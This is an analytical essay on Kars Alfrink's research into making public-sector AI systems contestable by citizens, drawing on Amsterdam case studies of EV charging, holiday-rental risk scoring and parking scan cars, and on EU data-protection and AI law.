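# Kars Alfrink on democratic control of public-sector AI beyond transparency

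## Why Alfrink thinks explanations do not give citizens control

Kars Alfrink is a Dutch interaction designer and design researcher who studies how governments use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, and what those people can do when they disagree. According to his TU Delft staff page, *C.P. (Kars) Alfrink*, he has worked in design for more than fifteen years as a consultant, entrepreneur and educator. He began doctoral research at Delft University of Technology in 2018 and defended his thesis in May 2024. He was still at Delft, as a postdoctoral researcher, in March 2026, when he gave the talk behind *Designing AI for Autonomy as a Political Project* (2026), a post on his blog, Leapfroglog.

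Alfrink agrees that citizens need information about government algorithms, but he denies that it gives them control. Much of his work starts from this disagreement with ethics guidelines and city policies, which tend to prescribe transparency when people worry about such algorithms. The reasoning is that if officials show how a system works and explain its decisions, citizens can judge whether it is fair.

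In *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, Alfrink (2024) uses "public AI" to mean adaptive data analysis that supports or automates decisions in the public sector. Such a system need not use machine learning, so the term covers a charging post that follows a few fixed rules as well as a model that has learned from years of fraud cases. A system is contestable if it is open and responsive to dispute throughout its life, from design to daily use. If a city accepts complaints but never changes anything, its system is open but not responsive.

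Alfrink wants contestability to protect autonomy, which he defines, following the philosopher Carina Prunkl, as a person's effective capacity for self-government. It has two parts: authenticity, or holding beliefs and values free from manipulation, and agency, or being able to act on them with meaningful options. Alfrink (2025), in *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, adds that this capacity depends on institutions and social norms as well as on the individual, and *People's Compute* (2025) extends the concern from single applications to the infrastructure beneath them. His case against relying on transparency depends heavily on the distinction between authenticity and agency. An explanation can give a driver a true belief about why her car is charging slowly, but more information may not give her the agency to do anything about it.

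### From knowing to changing

Alfrink's argument begins with the difference between a citizen and a customer. Someone who dislikes how a streaming service picks songs can cancel the subscription. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and objecting in order to change things. Governments use AI systems to carry out policy, and these systems affect people who never chose to use them. Those people often have no other city government to switch to. Alfrink thinks that even citizens who could leave are entitled to more than exit, because a democratic government is supposed to be accountable to them for its policies.

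Alfrink next argues that full transparency is impossible anyway. Complete disclosure can expose personal data, help people game the system and reveal a company's trade secrets, and some machine-learned models are hard for people to interpret however much their operators publish. This is true, but it matters less for the simple rule-based systems that his definition also covers, such as a charging post whose rules a city could print on a poster.

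Alfrink's stronger argument is that the poster would still leave something out. He treats a public AI system as a combination of software, officials, contractors, procedures and policy. He draws on Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, two critics of the transparency ideal, who argue that making a model visible is not the same as holding that whole arrangement to account. A driver may learn from a screen that shared cars charge first, but not who decided that, who defined a shared car, or whom she would have to persuade to change the rule.

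Even if the driver learned all of this, she might still object. In *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*, an opinion piece for his university's website, Alfrink (2023) asked, "What good is an explanation when you disagree with the AI?" The question depends on the difference between an explanation, which covers how a decision came about, and a justification, which covers why it is right by some outside norm, such as a law or a policy aim. A driver who thinks shared cars should wait their turn understands the mechanism but rejects the norm behind it. A clearer account of the mechanism would not help her argue against that norm or give her anyone to argue with.

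Alfrink finds some empirical support for this in earlier research on commercial platforms. Airbnb hosts felt anxious about an algorithm they could only partly see into. When Yelp's users learned more about its review algorithm, some adjusted their behaviour to suit it and others left. Neither group gained much influence over how the platform worked. Airbnb and Yelp are private companies, though, so a test that Alfrink helped to run is more relevant to public-sector AI.

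### The Amsterdam charge point

An electric car draws a lot of power, and local grids can struggle when many drivers plug in at once. To manage this, Amsterdam's Flexpower system charges cars faster when solar energy is available and slower around peak hours. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions in transparent urban AI*, report that the system had 452 stations with 904 charging points at the time of their study. A driver may therefore get different amounts of electricity from the same post in the same hour on different days, with no visible reason.

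The grid operator Alliander and the charging institute ElaadNL had worried about this since 2016, when they commissioned the design agency The Incredible Machine to find ways of making smart charging transparent. The agency first designed a speculative charging station with a visual style based on video games. In 2019, the municipality joined a follow-up project to develop an interface that could work with existing Flexpower posts. Alfrink and his supervisor Gerd Kortuem advised on the design and then led its evaluation. *Designing a Smart Electric Vehicle Charge Point of Algorithmic Transparency* (Alfrink, Doorn and colleagues, 2020), an early workshop paper on the project, describes a ten-month collaboration.

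Drivers saw a full-size cardboard copy of an Amsterdam charge point with a tablet on top. The tablet showed slides, which a researcher advanced with a hidden remote control. They listed the "rules" that governed charging, the current state of each rule and, once charging began, its effect on the speed. The last screen looked like a till receipt and showed the total charge, any rules that had changed while the driver was away, and a code to scan for a digital copy. According to TU Delft's *Designing the sparks for a conversation*, an interview with Alfrink, the prototype also let users file a complaint if they thought the charging speed was unfair.

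The design agency had interviewed five drivers early on to learn what users needed. The evaluation involved nine others, two women and seven men, with five taking part on one day and four on another. The researchers recruited them on the spot at a fast-charging site in the middle of the Netherlands, told them only that this was a "smart" charge point, asked them to think aloud while they used it, and then interviewed them. To compare the drivers with the "experts" who design and govern such systems, Alfrink and colleagues relied on project documents such as the funding proposal and slide decks. They did not interview the experts, so the expert view in the study is closer to the project's official position than to what any one engineer or civil servant believed.

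Alfrink and colleagues found three tensions between the two groups, one of which concerned information. In the documents, a system was transparent if it gave truthful information about automated decisions, and the more of the "black box" it showed, the better. Drivers found this information a burden. Most began the charging session incorrectly even though the instructions were on the opening screen, and several complained that there was too much to read. "I just want to charge," one told the researchers. The first version gave the charging speed in amperes, which meant little to people who wanted to know when the battery would be full.

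The project partners and the drivers also had different worries. The partners feared that hidden decisions would put people off smart charging. The drivers mostly did not mind that a machine was deciding, and one thought she ought not to have a choice between her own convenience and the common interest. But they were annoyed that shared cars got priority, and none of the nine drove one. (The researchers' description of Flexpower mentions no such rule, though the earlier speculative design had one.) One Amsterdam resident connected the rule to the city's left-leaning politics and feared that politicians would push it further. This objection is to the policy, and it would apply equally if a human attendant enforced the rule.

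The third tension, which matters most for Alfrink's argument, was about control. The experts assumed that people could act on an explanation. Drivers thought the list of rules was a set of options they could choose from. They tried to work out which one to pick and expected to trade speed against price, and one liked the idea of doing a good deed by giving way to a shared car. Then they discovered that they had no choice. "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?" one asked about the information on the screen. When the researchers asked what they would do about a decision they disliked, most said they would look for a different charge point, and one would complain on Twitter. Hardly anyone thought of approaching the people who ran the system.

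A study with nine drivers and a cardboard box cannot show how common these reactions are. The sample was affluent and highly educated, as electric-car drivers then tended to be, and the system followed fixed rules. The stakes were also low, since many drivers treat a charge on the street as a bonus while they shop. Someone facing a fine of thousands of euros might read every line on the screen. Some of the irritation plainly came from bad units and crowded screens, which better design could fix. The researchers also did not build a second version with real controls, so the claim that control would have made the explanations worthwhile remains a reasonable guess. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that opening the system up further might have made overwhelmed drivers even more anxious.

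The study also fits awkwardly with the first step of the argument. These drivers had other charge points, and many could charge at home or at work, so their preference for exit may have been sensible. Alfrink reads it as a sign that transparency on its own turns citizens into consumers, but in this case they may have more or less been consumers already and behaved accordingly. If the complaint function worked as the interview describes, it is also telling that none of them spontaneously mentioned using the receipt to challenge anything. A link on a screen may be too limited a channel to count as voice.

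The study does show, more narrowly, that a careful team with good intentions built an explanation that raised an expectation of control the system could not meet. That is enough to refute the assumption that explanations automatically empower people. The 2020 workshop paper had concluded, more harshly, that transparency benefits professionals more than the citizens it is supposed to serve. By 2022 the conclusion was more constructive: transparency should be a process of communication between experts and citizens, with channels for citizens to respond.

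### Who should have to check the system

The drivers' complaint about workload is also a political one. If a government publishes an explanation and leaves the rest to the public, citizens have to read it, assess whether the system is fair and act if it is not. In his thesis Alfrink calls this "responsibilization" and argues that citizens should refuse it. He thinks they should be able to expect a public AI system to meet adequate standards of safety and reliability before it reaches them, as they would expect of a bridge. When something does go wrong, reporting it should be trivial, and the organisation in charge should be ready to respond. He also wants governments to avoid technologies that make failures expensive or later changes unaffordable.

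This seems right, but it applies to his own remedy too. A right to dispute a decision also gives citizens work, because somebody has to notice the error, find the form and write the letter. The demand is consistent only if contestation supplements the government's own checks and never replaces them. Alfrink holds this view, and he includes testing and monitoring by the operator among the practices that make a system contestable.

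### Disputing what one does not understand

The obvious objection is that people cannot dispute what they do not understand. If so, Alfrink has played down something contestation depends on. The objection has serious support in law. In *Enabling contestation*, a University of Amsterdam dissertation on AI in the courts, Metikoš (2026) warns that litigants may be unable to contest important evidence or legal arguments when nobody explains how judges' AI tools work and how judges use them. Metikoš concludes in the summary that a right to an explanation is a substantive requirement that safeguards "contestation by design".

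Alfrink's main source for the opposite view is the philosopher Joel Walmsley. In *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* (2020), Walmsley distinguishes "outward" from "functional" transparency. Outward transparency means being honest about what a system is for, what it can do and whether one is dealing with a machine at all. Functional transparency concerns the system's inner workings and is often unattainable with machine learning. In those cases, he suggests, a person can still challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it.

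His running example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and which judges in several US states have consulted. The company keeps its calculations secret, but a defendant can still bring evidence that the score is wrong, provided the judge treats the score as one piece of evidence among others. Walmsley adds that developers can ask users during design whether the outputs seem accurate and fair, and that a system that learns from feedback can treat a successful challenge as an error signal.

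The COMPAS case also shows the claim's limits. A defendant can dispute her score using what she knows about her own life, but it is much harder for her to show that the tool discriminates. Walmsley concedes that officials can usually give a plausible reason for a single biased decision, while bias against a group shows up in statistics. An individual rarely has those statistics. He also grants that nobody can judge how much accuracy to give up for fairness without knowing how a system works. So the objection fails for many individual errors but succeeds for many systemic ones, the kind Alfrink most wants citizens to be able to challenge.

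Walmsley offered his proposal tentatively, as a substitute for functional transparency where that is impossible. At one point in the thesis, Alfrink refers to "the claim that contestability is a more effective alternative to transparency", which is stronger than Walmsley's proposal and stronger than Alfrink needs. In the concluding chapter he gives his considered position, that transparency is "essential for contestability, but alone, it is not enough". The 2023 opinion piece also called it essential to explain and justify how AI systems work.

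That concession settles most of the disagreement with the objector, but leaves the question of which information people need in order to object. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, which Alfrink wrote with Yurrita, Verma and others, examines this question in the detection of illegal holiday rentals, where far more is at stake than a slow charge. Amsterdam tested a risk model for this purpose, and the fines ran from €8,700 to €21,750. A resident under investigation may have little use for a diagram of the model, but she needs to know that somebody reported her and that an algorithm rated the report as high-risk. Otherwise, as Alfrink points out, the investigation can seem to come out of nowhere.

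## What contestability adds to human review and GDPR Article 22

European law may give a resident in that position only limited help. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, contains a right that sounds much like Alfrink's idea. It lets people demand human intervention in some automated decisions, express their point of view and contest the outcome. But the right covers fewer decisions than this suggests, and it is weakest for decisions made by governments.

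### What the law gives

Article 22 applies only to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. It forbids such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract between her and the organisation, she has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

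The rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision are the minimum safeguards for Article 22's contract and consent exceptions. Governments seldom rely on either exception. They usually act under legislation, so the safeguards depend on that legislation. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR permits automated decisions that a public task requires, but not if they are based on profiling, which includes most risk scores.

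The word "solely" also seems to let an organisation avoid Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of the process. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the agency knew how the score was produced but had officially decided nothing.

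In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check (C-203/22). It held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that sending a formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs both sides' interests.

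This ruling addresses part of a complaint in Alfrink's earlier thesis, that the GDPR's "so-called 'right to explanation'" suffers from a constrained scope and ambiguous language. The complaint is a single sentence and concerns explanations, not the right to contest. His main theoretical paper, *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), adds little on the law and never mentions Article 22 by name. Citing the legal scholar Maja Brkan, Alfrink and his colleagues note that the GDPR ties the right to human intervention to fully automated decisions. They doubt that full automation is easy to distinguish from partial automation in practice, because people design, build and operate every system. They conclude that people have a "right to human intervention throughout the AI system lifecycle". This makes sense as a moral claim, but Article 22 does not grant a right that broad.

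Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an effort to cut compliance costs for business. It would reword Article 22 as a list of cases where automated decisions are permitted, and would let companies automate a contract decision even where a person could have made it. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reported the next day that they still had to negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission. The existing Article 22 stands until the institutions agree.

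The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a right to explanation in Article 86. People who believe a decision significantly harms them can ask what the main elements of the decision were and what role an AI system played, if the decision draws on the output of a listed "high-risk" system. This right applies even when a human makes the decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 misses, but it does not entitle people to have the decision changed. Under the Act, Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but in its package the Commission also proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems that the article refers to.

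### Why a person in the loop is not enough

Alfrink would not be satisfied even if the law guaranteed a human reviewer for every decision, partly for practical reasons. A reviewer who sees only what the system displays has little basis for disagreeing with it, and one without the authority to change the outcome can only communicate it. Alfrink and colleagues take these points from Brkan and another legal scholar, Marco Almada. They also concede that a human reviewer may be biased and do worse than the machine, so they want organisations to compare their performance.

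A well-informed official with real authority could reopen a file, check it carefully and confirm the decision without ever speaking to the person concerned. The legal philosopher Claudio Sarra, whom Alfrink and colleagues follow here, regards this as human intervention but not contestation. Contesting a decision means mounting a defence against it, which requires arguments, information about the case to support them, and someone to answer them. Alfrink therefore requires a real exchange between the decision subject (the person affected) and the human controller (the official who can correct the system).

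Alfrink and colleagues conclude that no machine could handle such disputes alone, because computation can be used to answer "how" but not "why". That reason looks weaker now that language models can generate fluent arguments about norms. A stronger objection to leaving disputes to machines is that somebody has to be answerable for the decision and able to reverse it.

Following the computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, Alfrink and colleagues also want officials in this exchange to justify decisions as well as explain them. Otherwise a system's own behavior can become the standard by which people judge it. For example, a city might find most illegal rentals in the streets it inspects most often. A model that learns from those cases will rate the same streets as risky, and an explanation could accurately describe this. To justify a decision, the city would have to refer to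 something outside the model, such as the housing rules.

Some evidence suggests that human review can be a formality. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, cites Alfrink's study of Amsterdam's parking camera cars as an example of human oversight that serves legal compliance more than quality control. But according to Alfrink's thesis, the city added a human check after discovering that some drivers had good reasons for not paying, such as unloading at the kerb. That sounds like quality control, so the criticism cannot apply to everything the reviewers do.

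Yurrita Semperena also tested elements of Article 22 in an online experiment. Explanations and appeal procedures made people see a decision process as fairer, but there was no evidence that human oversight did. A follow-up study found a benefit from human intervention, and Yurrita Semperena concluded that "human intervention" should cover more than a person making the final decision. Both studies measured perceived fairness, and a process that people see as fair can still produce wrong decisions.

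### Turning the principle into a design

*Contestable AI by Design* was an attempt to tell designers what to build. Alfrink and colleagues searched an academic database for papers from 2016 to 2021 that combined AI, design and some word for dispute. They screened the results by hand, followed the citations in both directions and kept 19 sources that described something a developer or organisation could do. Alfrink grouped the relevant passages by theme, which produced a framework of five features for a system and six practices for the people responsible for it.

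The features are built-in safeguards, interactive control, explanations, human review on request, and tools for outside scrutiny. The practices begin before coding, when the organisation assesses possible harms and decides who may contest what. During design, people with opposing interests argue over how the system should represent them, which Alfrink and colleagues call an "agonistic" approach. Developers test the system before launch. Afterwards, its operators monitor it and treat appeals as evidence of faults. Throughout its life, the organisation teaches staff and citizens about the system's limits, and independent bodies inspect it.

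Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, that many of the papers propose untested measures, and that most discuss no particular setting. The framework also comes without instructions for use, and it probably does not suit urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car. The paper's summary lists 14 sources that discuss human review but only two that discuss built-in safeguards. A more fundamental problem is that a review of papers about contestability mostly collects the views of people who favour it, so their agreement shows which ideas are popular in the field but not whether those ideas work.

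### The holiday-rental model

Amsterdam's risk model for illegal holiday rentals is a harder test than the charge point. Residents may let their homes to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time, and must notify the city. When a neighbour or rental platform reports an address, the model estimates the probability of an illegal rental. The model is a random forest trained on housing cases from the previous five years. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of that data. An official sees the score and the factors that raised or lowered it, and decides whether to investigate. If so, officers visit the address, and an enforcement lawyer decides whether there was a violation.

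It is unclear how much the city ever used the model. Alfrink's thesis describes a pilot from July 2020. Yurrita Semperena reports that the pandemic delayed data collection and that the city had still not deployed the system in January 2024. The entry *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals* in the national Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives July 2022 as the start date and now marks the model as out of use.

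Article 22 probably would not have protected a resident against the fine. According to the Algorithm Register entry, there is "no automated decision-making", since staff investigate and decide. In the SCHUFA case a poor score almost always led to a refusal, whereas here the fine depends on what the officers find. A lawyer could argue instead that selecting an address for a visit is itself a significant decision. According to the same entry, the model has "a substantial influence" on the order in which staff handle reports, so a court would want to know how often they depart from its ranking. If Article 22 did apply, the city would have a more serious problem than the missing right to contest, because the Dutch exception for public tasks does not cover profiling.

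The AI Act is not an obvious remedy either. Yurrita Semperena classes the model as high-risk because it serves law enforcement, but the Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, and the fines here are administrative. The resident can still object to a fine within six weeks under ordinary Dutch administrative law, but that procedure covers the fine, not the score that led officers to visit her home.

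The framework would add protection at this earlier stage. The middle column of the table below summarises what Alfrink and colleagues ask for in general. The right column gives illustrative examples, which are not their proposals.

| Feature | What it requires | What it could add here |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone, such as a second system that checks its output | An automatic check of high scores against the rentals that residents have notified |
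| Interactive control | Ways to correct or override an output, or to supply missing context | A new score once an official or resident has corrected outdated address data |
| Explanations | An account of the decision and its legal context, with a justification | Notice of the report and the score, and of the rule the resident may have broken |
| Human review on request | A dialogue with somebody who can change the decision | A conversation, before any fine, with an official who can close the case |
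| Tools for scrutiny | Information that lets outsiders judge the system as a whole | Error rates by neighbourhood, and a comparison with staff working without the model |

Some of this would be awkward in practice, because notifying residents before a visit would also warn those who were breaking the rules. The city could reasonably notify residents afterwards, but by then inspectors would already have visited innocent households. The framework does not settle such conflicts.

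Amsterdam followed some of the practices. It used software to look for bias, gave staff workshops on the risks of algorithms and appointed somebody to monitor the model. Its published description does not mention any role for residents in the design or any procedure for disputing a score. The sources also differ on which data were used. Alfrink's description of the case includes gender and family composition, but the register entry includes neither.

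### What people would want if the letter came

Yurrita and colleagues asked people who could be subject to such a decision what they would need in this scenario. In the summer of 2023 they interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Equal numbers had low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Each participant read a made-up news item about the model and then a letter, apparently from their own city. The letter warned them about an illegal rental, mentioned the maximum fine and gave them six weeks to object by phone. Finally, they saw an information sheet about how the system worked.

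All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet gave a simulated answer: the street code contributed most to the risk, followed by whether the person reporting the address was anonymous. One participant said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." The explanation did not help because living on a particular street is not an offence that people could admit or deny.

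Participants with little knowledge of AI mostly did not care how the model worked, because they could not see how to use the information. Those with more knowledge asked about data and bias. Generally only people with experience of AI fairness wanted to question how developers had built the model. Few individuals, then, will know where to look for systemic faults. Participants suggested acting together, perhaps led by experts, when the dispute was about the system and not just their own case.

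In their own cases, the participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen. Many also wanted help from an independent third party, because the city would know much more than they did. Other researchers have started to design for such helpers. *Humans in the contestability loop* (2026) describes an interface that helps social counsellors contest a welfare-fraud system. The participants also agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their job. One wanted city employees to contest the AI before sending anyone a letter.

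Participants were reacting to a hypothetical case. The letter also said the city had already found an illegal rental, whereas in Amsterdam's procedure officers would have visited first, and this may have strengthened the demand for proof. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and posters at their university, and many participants had a background in computing, engineering or law. A tenant with less education and no property to let might want something else, or might not reply to the letter.

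Meeting these wishes would also cost money, and Yurrita Semperena points out that they conflict with civil servants' limited capacity. Amsterdam wanted the model because it had too few inspectors, but the city could end up spending the time saved on conversations with the people the model flagged. Yurrita Semperena suggests that if a city can provide neither effective oversight nor a proper hearing, it may have to stop using the system.

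### When the rules are the problem

Experts in regulation see a further limit. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), another paper Alfrink co-wrote, reports interviews with 14 of them, including some who had worked on the AI Act. They sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, discussed a welfare case and commented on a map of 648 academic papers. The case came from France, where the family benefits agency scores 13 million households for fraud risk and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation.

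Most of the experts treated explanation as a precondition for contestation. As one put it, "contesting presupposes understanding." But some meant a "descriptive" explanation of how a system technically works, and others meant a "normative" one, which is close to Alfrink's justification and also covers who is responsible. The experts thought contestation needs the normative kind.

They were much less sure what contestability was. When sorting the cards, they readily made a pile for transparency but spread the means of contestation across appeals, audits and legal remedies. Several did not know the term or the design research behind it. Schmude and colleagues put this down to poor communication between disciplines. It could also mean that lawyers already have good words for most of these things, such as "appeal" and "redress". Those words don't cover disputes during design, before there is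 any decision to appeal against.

One expert, asked to advise a fictional benefits claimant whom the French system had flagged, replied that "she doesn't stand a chance". The indicators counted against people like her, she could hardly change them, and the expert believed that this was deliberate. A fair hearing might clear her, but the same indicators would flag the next claimant. Several experts therefore expected little from individual challenges until the policy changed. They had more hope for collective action, in court or through civil society organisations and ombudspersons.

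Dutch courts had already shown that this can work. According to Dutch News' *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets* (2020), the city had to withdraw €400,000 in holiday-rental fines as it prepared to test its model. In the same month, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a government system that combined official records to list people who might be committing welfare or housing fraud. Civil society groups brought the case, and the judges relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, not on Article 22.

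## From a public register to routes for dispute in Amsterdam

People can bring a lawsuit like the one against SyRI only if they know the system exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities in the world to set up public algorithm registers in 2019, according to the government article *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (Digital Government, 2026). Amsterdam invited readers of its register to give feedback on the systems (City of Amsterdam, 2021). On 1 January 2025, the city merged its list into the national Algorithm Register, which held 1,450 descriptions by June 2026. The national register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page lists about 60 systems, including several that the city has stopped using.

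### What a register entry offers

The Algorithm Register's *Tax enforcement* entry describes Amsterdam's camera cars, which Dutch officials call scan cars. It covers their purpose, the data they collect, what the algorithms do and what staff check. It also lists the city's privacy and ethics assessments and gives an email address. The entry includes the address of a separate website for objecting to fines, but no procedure for objecting to the system itself. Its start date of July 2022 is also doubtful, because the cars were on the road years earlier.

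In *Contestable Camera Cars*, a study of how Amsterdam could open such systems to dispute, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) credit the city with considerable progress on transparency. But they think it relies on explanations, such as those in the register, and is less interested in justifying its decisions. The parking entry partly supports this. Its "Considerations" field is blank, whereas Utrecht discusses privacy and justice for disabled drivers in its scan-car entry in the Algorithm Register. Amsterdam does give reasons elsewhere in its entry, saying that parking checks keep the city liveable and that catching people who don't pay is fair to those who do. But it doesn't say what it weighed against these aims.

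The register's defenders see value in publishing but do not claim it is enough. In the Digital Government article, Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, argues that secrecy causes distrust, that citizens cannot effectively challenge decisions without transparency, and that describing an algorithm openly pushes the organisation to stay critical of it. Suzie Kewal of the interior ministry says registration gives regulators somewhere to begin and calls it "just the starting point" for a discussion of risks and of whether to stop using some systems.

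Regulators do use the register, though often to find out what is missing from it. The national audit office found only 5% of 433 central government AI systems there, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), reports that at least 40 municipalities use scan cars, but the register showed only about 15. Five of the nine municipalities that answered the authority's survey still had no entry in December 2025, a year after it wrote to them about their cars.

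### How a parked car becomes a fine

A camera car photographs a parked car. Software finds the number plate, reads the characters and blurs any bystanders. The system then checks the plate against the National Parking Register, a database of permits and payments. According to Alfrink and colleagues, a driver who has not paid has five minutes after the scan to pay.

If she does not, an inspector at the company that runs parking enforcement for the city looks at four photographs. The inspector checks whether the software read the plate correctly and looks for exceptional circumstances, such as unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If the inspector is unsure, a colleague goes to the spot by scooter. Otherwise the case goes to the municipal tax office, which looks up the owner and sends the fine. Legally, the fine is a demand for unpaid tax. It consists of the parking fee the driver should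 have paid and the municipality's enforcement costs, which national rules capped at €78.80 per fine in 2025.

The driver has six weeks to object on a dedicated website, where she can see the photographs. A free outside service will also object on her behalf. If the city rejects her objection, she can go to an administrative judge. The city added the website only after deploying the cars, and Alfrink partly credits the city's "vocal citizens" for the addition.

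This is a fairly good route for disputing a single fine, because the driver gets the evidence and can respond to it, and an official can cancel the fine. The human check before the fine is harder to judge. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a report by the local broadcaster AT5 that reviewers assess dozens of images a minute, and warns that people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. A still photograph may also not show that somebody is unloading.

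### How many fines are wrong

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens estimates that Dutch municipalities issue three to five million scan-car fines a year and that more than 10% are unjustified. Dutch News' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) put the number of mistakes at 500,000. In the municipalities it surveyed, the authority found that about 10% of all fines were cancelled after drivers objected. It reasoned that the true share of wrongful fines must be higher, because some wrongly fined drivers never object. The national totals are rough, since the authority scaled them up from a handful of municipalities. It also concludes that scan cars have sharply increased the share of wrongful fines, but concedes elsewhere that its data do not allow a comparison with enforcement without scan cars.

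Agora Verkehrswende's *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026), a German chart based on the city's analysis, shows about 62 million checks a year, of which 1.2% led to a fine. Drivers contested 17.7% of the fines and won 63.9% of those disputes, so the city cancelled about 83,000 fines, or 11% of the total. But it attributed 81.1% of the cancellations to drivers' own mistakes, which it forgave as a gesture of goodwill. Errors in scanning or interpreting the data accounted for only 8.4%, or about 7,000 fines.

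Whether one in nine Amsterdam fines is "wrong" therefore depends on whether people deserve to be fined for honest mistakes. A driver who pays for the wrong number plate, for instance, has broken the rule but still paid. Alfrink's approach gives the city a reason to look at these cases too, because if it has to forgive some 67,000 mistakes a year, the payment process or the rule may need to change.

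The same chart gives the cars' reliability as 99.9%, measured across all checks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that such figures mislead when the number of checks is so large. It recommends using the "false discovery rate", the share of fines that are wrongful. In its example, 1,000 scans lead to 11 fines, two of them wrongful, so the error rate is 0.2% of scans but about 18% of fines. People can also get several wrongful fines before the first letter arrives. One person who had reported a new number plate got nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp because the municipality had not recorded the change properly.

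### A camera car that citizens could change

The objection website deals with one fine at a time. Alfrink and colleagues also wanted to show how citizens might change the system, so they worked with a filmmaker on a video, just under two minutes long, about an imaginary camera car that looks for rubbish. Amsterdam had piloted something similar. In the video, the car spots rubbish, software maps it, and the city sends out its lorries.

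Then three things go wrong. People feel watched and avoid public spaces, the software mistakes somebody's belongings for rubbish, and the model becomes outdated, so lorries miss some places and rubbish piles up there. The citizens affected read an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree on what to do. The city then labels the car with its purpose, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images and retrains the model regularly.

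Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed them online, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. They grouped the obstacles the officials described into 13 challenges under three themes.

| Theme | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Enabling civic participation | Citizens' capacities, communication channels, feedback to developers, reporting inequality, limits of participation |
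| Ensuring democratic embedding | Democratic control, external oversight, dispute resolution |
| Building capacity for responsibility | Organisational limits, accountability infrastructure, civil servants' capacities, commissioning structures, scarce resources |

The officials were broadly sympathetic, but one observed that the video assumed "a very assertive citizen" and an official with the time and commitment to respond. Citizens and staff both misunderstood the technology. Some citizens wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded people's likenesses, and staff wrongly described a technical score of 0.8 as 80% accuracy. Ten of the 17 officials worked in innovation and research, mostly on pilots, and the study included no citizens. The study is good evidence of what reform-minded officials see as obstacles, but not of what drivers or benefit claimants would do with new powers.

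### The five loops

Alfrink and colleagues used these interviews to draw the five loops model, a diagram of the routes by which disputes can reach decisions, system development and policy. In the model, citizens elect a council and, indirectly, the city's executive. These politicians make policy, developers turn some of it into software, and the software and officials together make decisions about citizens. The loops let citizens object at different points in this process.

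In the first loop, a citizen appeals against a decision, as a driver does on the parking website. In the second, citizens take part in developing the system. Amsterdam already tested early versions of some systems with residents, but officials complained that the "usual suspects" turned up. To reach a more varied group, the city tried paying participants and going to festivals and community centres. Even a more varied group would have no mandate to speak for anyone else. Some officials also thought the government should not hide behind participation.

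The third loop leads to policy-making, where citizens can dispute the rule that the software carries out. In the case of parking, they might argue about which streets should have paid parking or how long unloading may take. Better participation in software design cannot settle such questions, because they are decided before design begins. In policy-making, Alfrink and colleagues want to renew existing forms of democratic oversight as well as direct participation.

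The fourth loop carries patterns in decisions and appeals back to developers, and the fifth carries them to policy-makers. Alfrink notes that unjustified fines may fall more often on parcel deliverers and on parents dropping off children. If many of these drivers won their appeals, developers could change how the system flags them, or the council could change the rule. Without these loops, the city may keep issuing the same kind of fine and then cancelling it on appeal.

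Alfrink and colleagues found that Amsterdam concentrated on the first two loops and neglected the other three. Officials who reviewed a system's output could report faults through the software used to manage the system, but citizens could not report them directly. The city also had no way to use citizens' corrections to retrain its models. The electoral chain was also incomplete, because a new council might change a policy but nobody routinely updated the software that carried out the old one.

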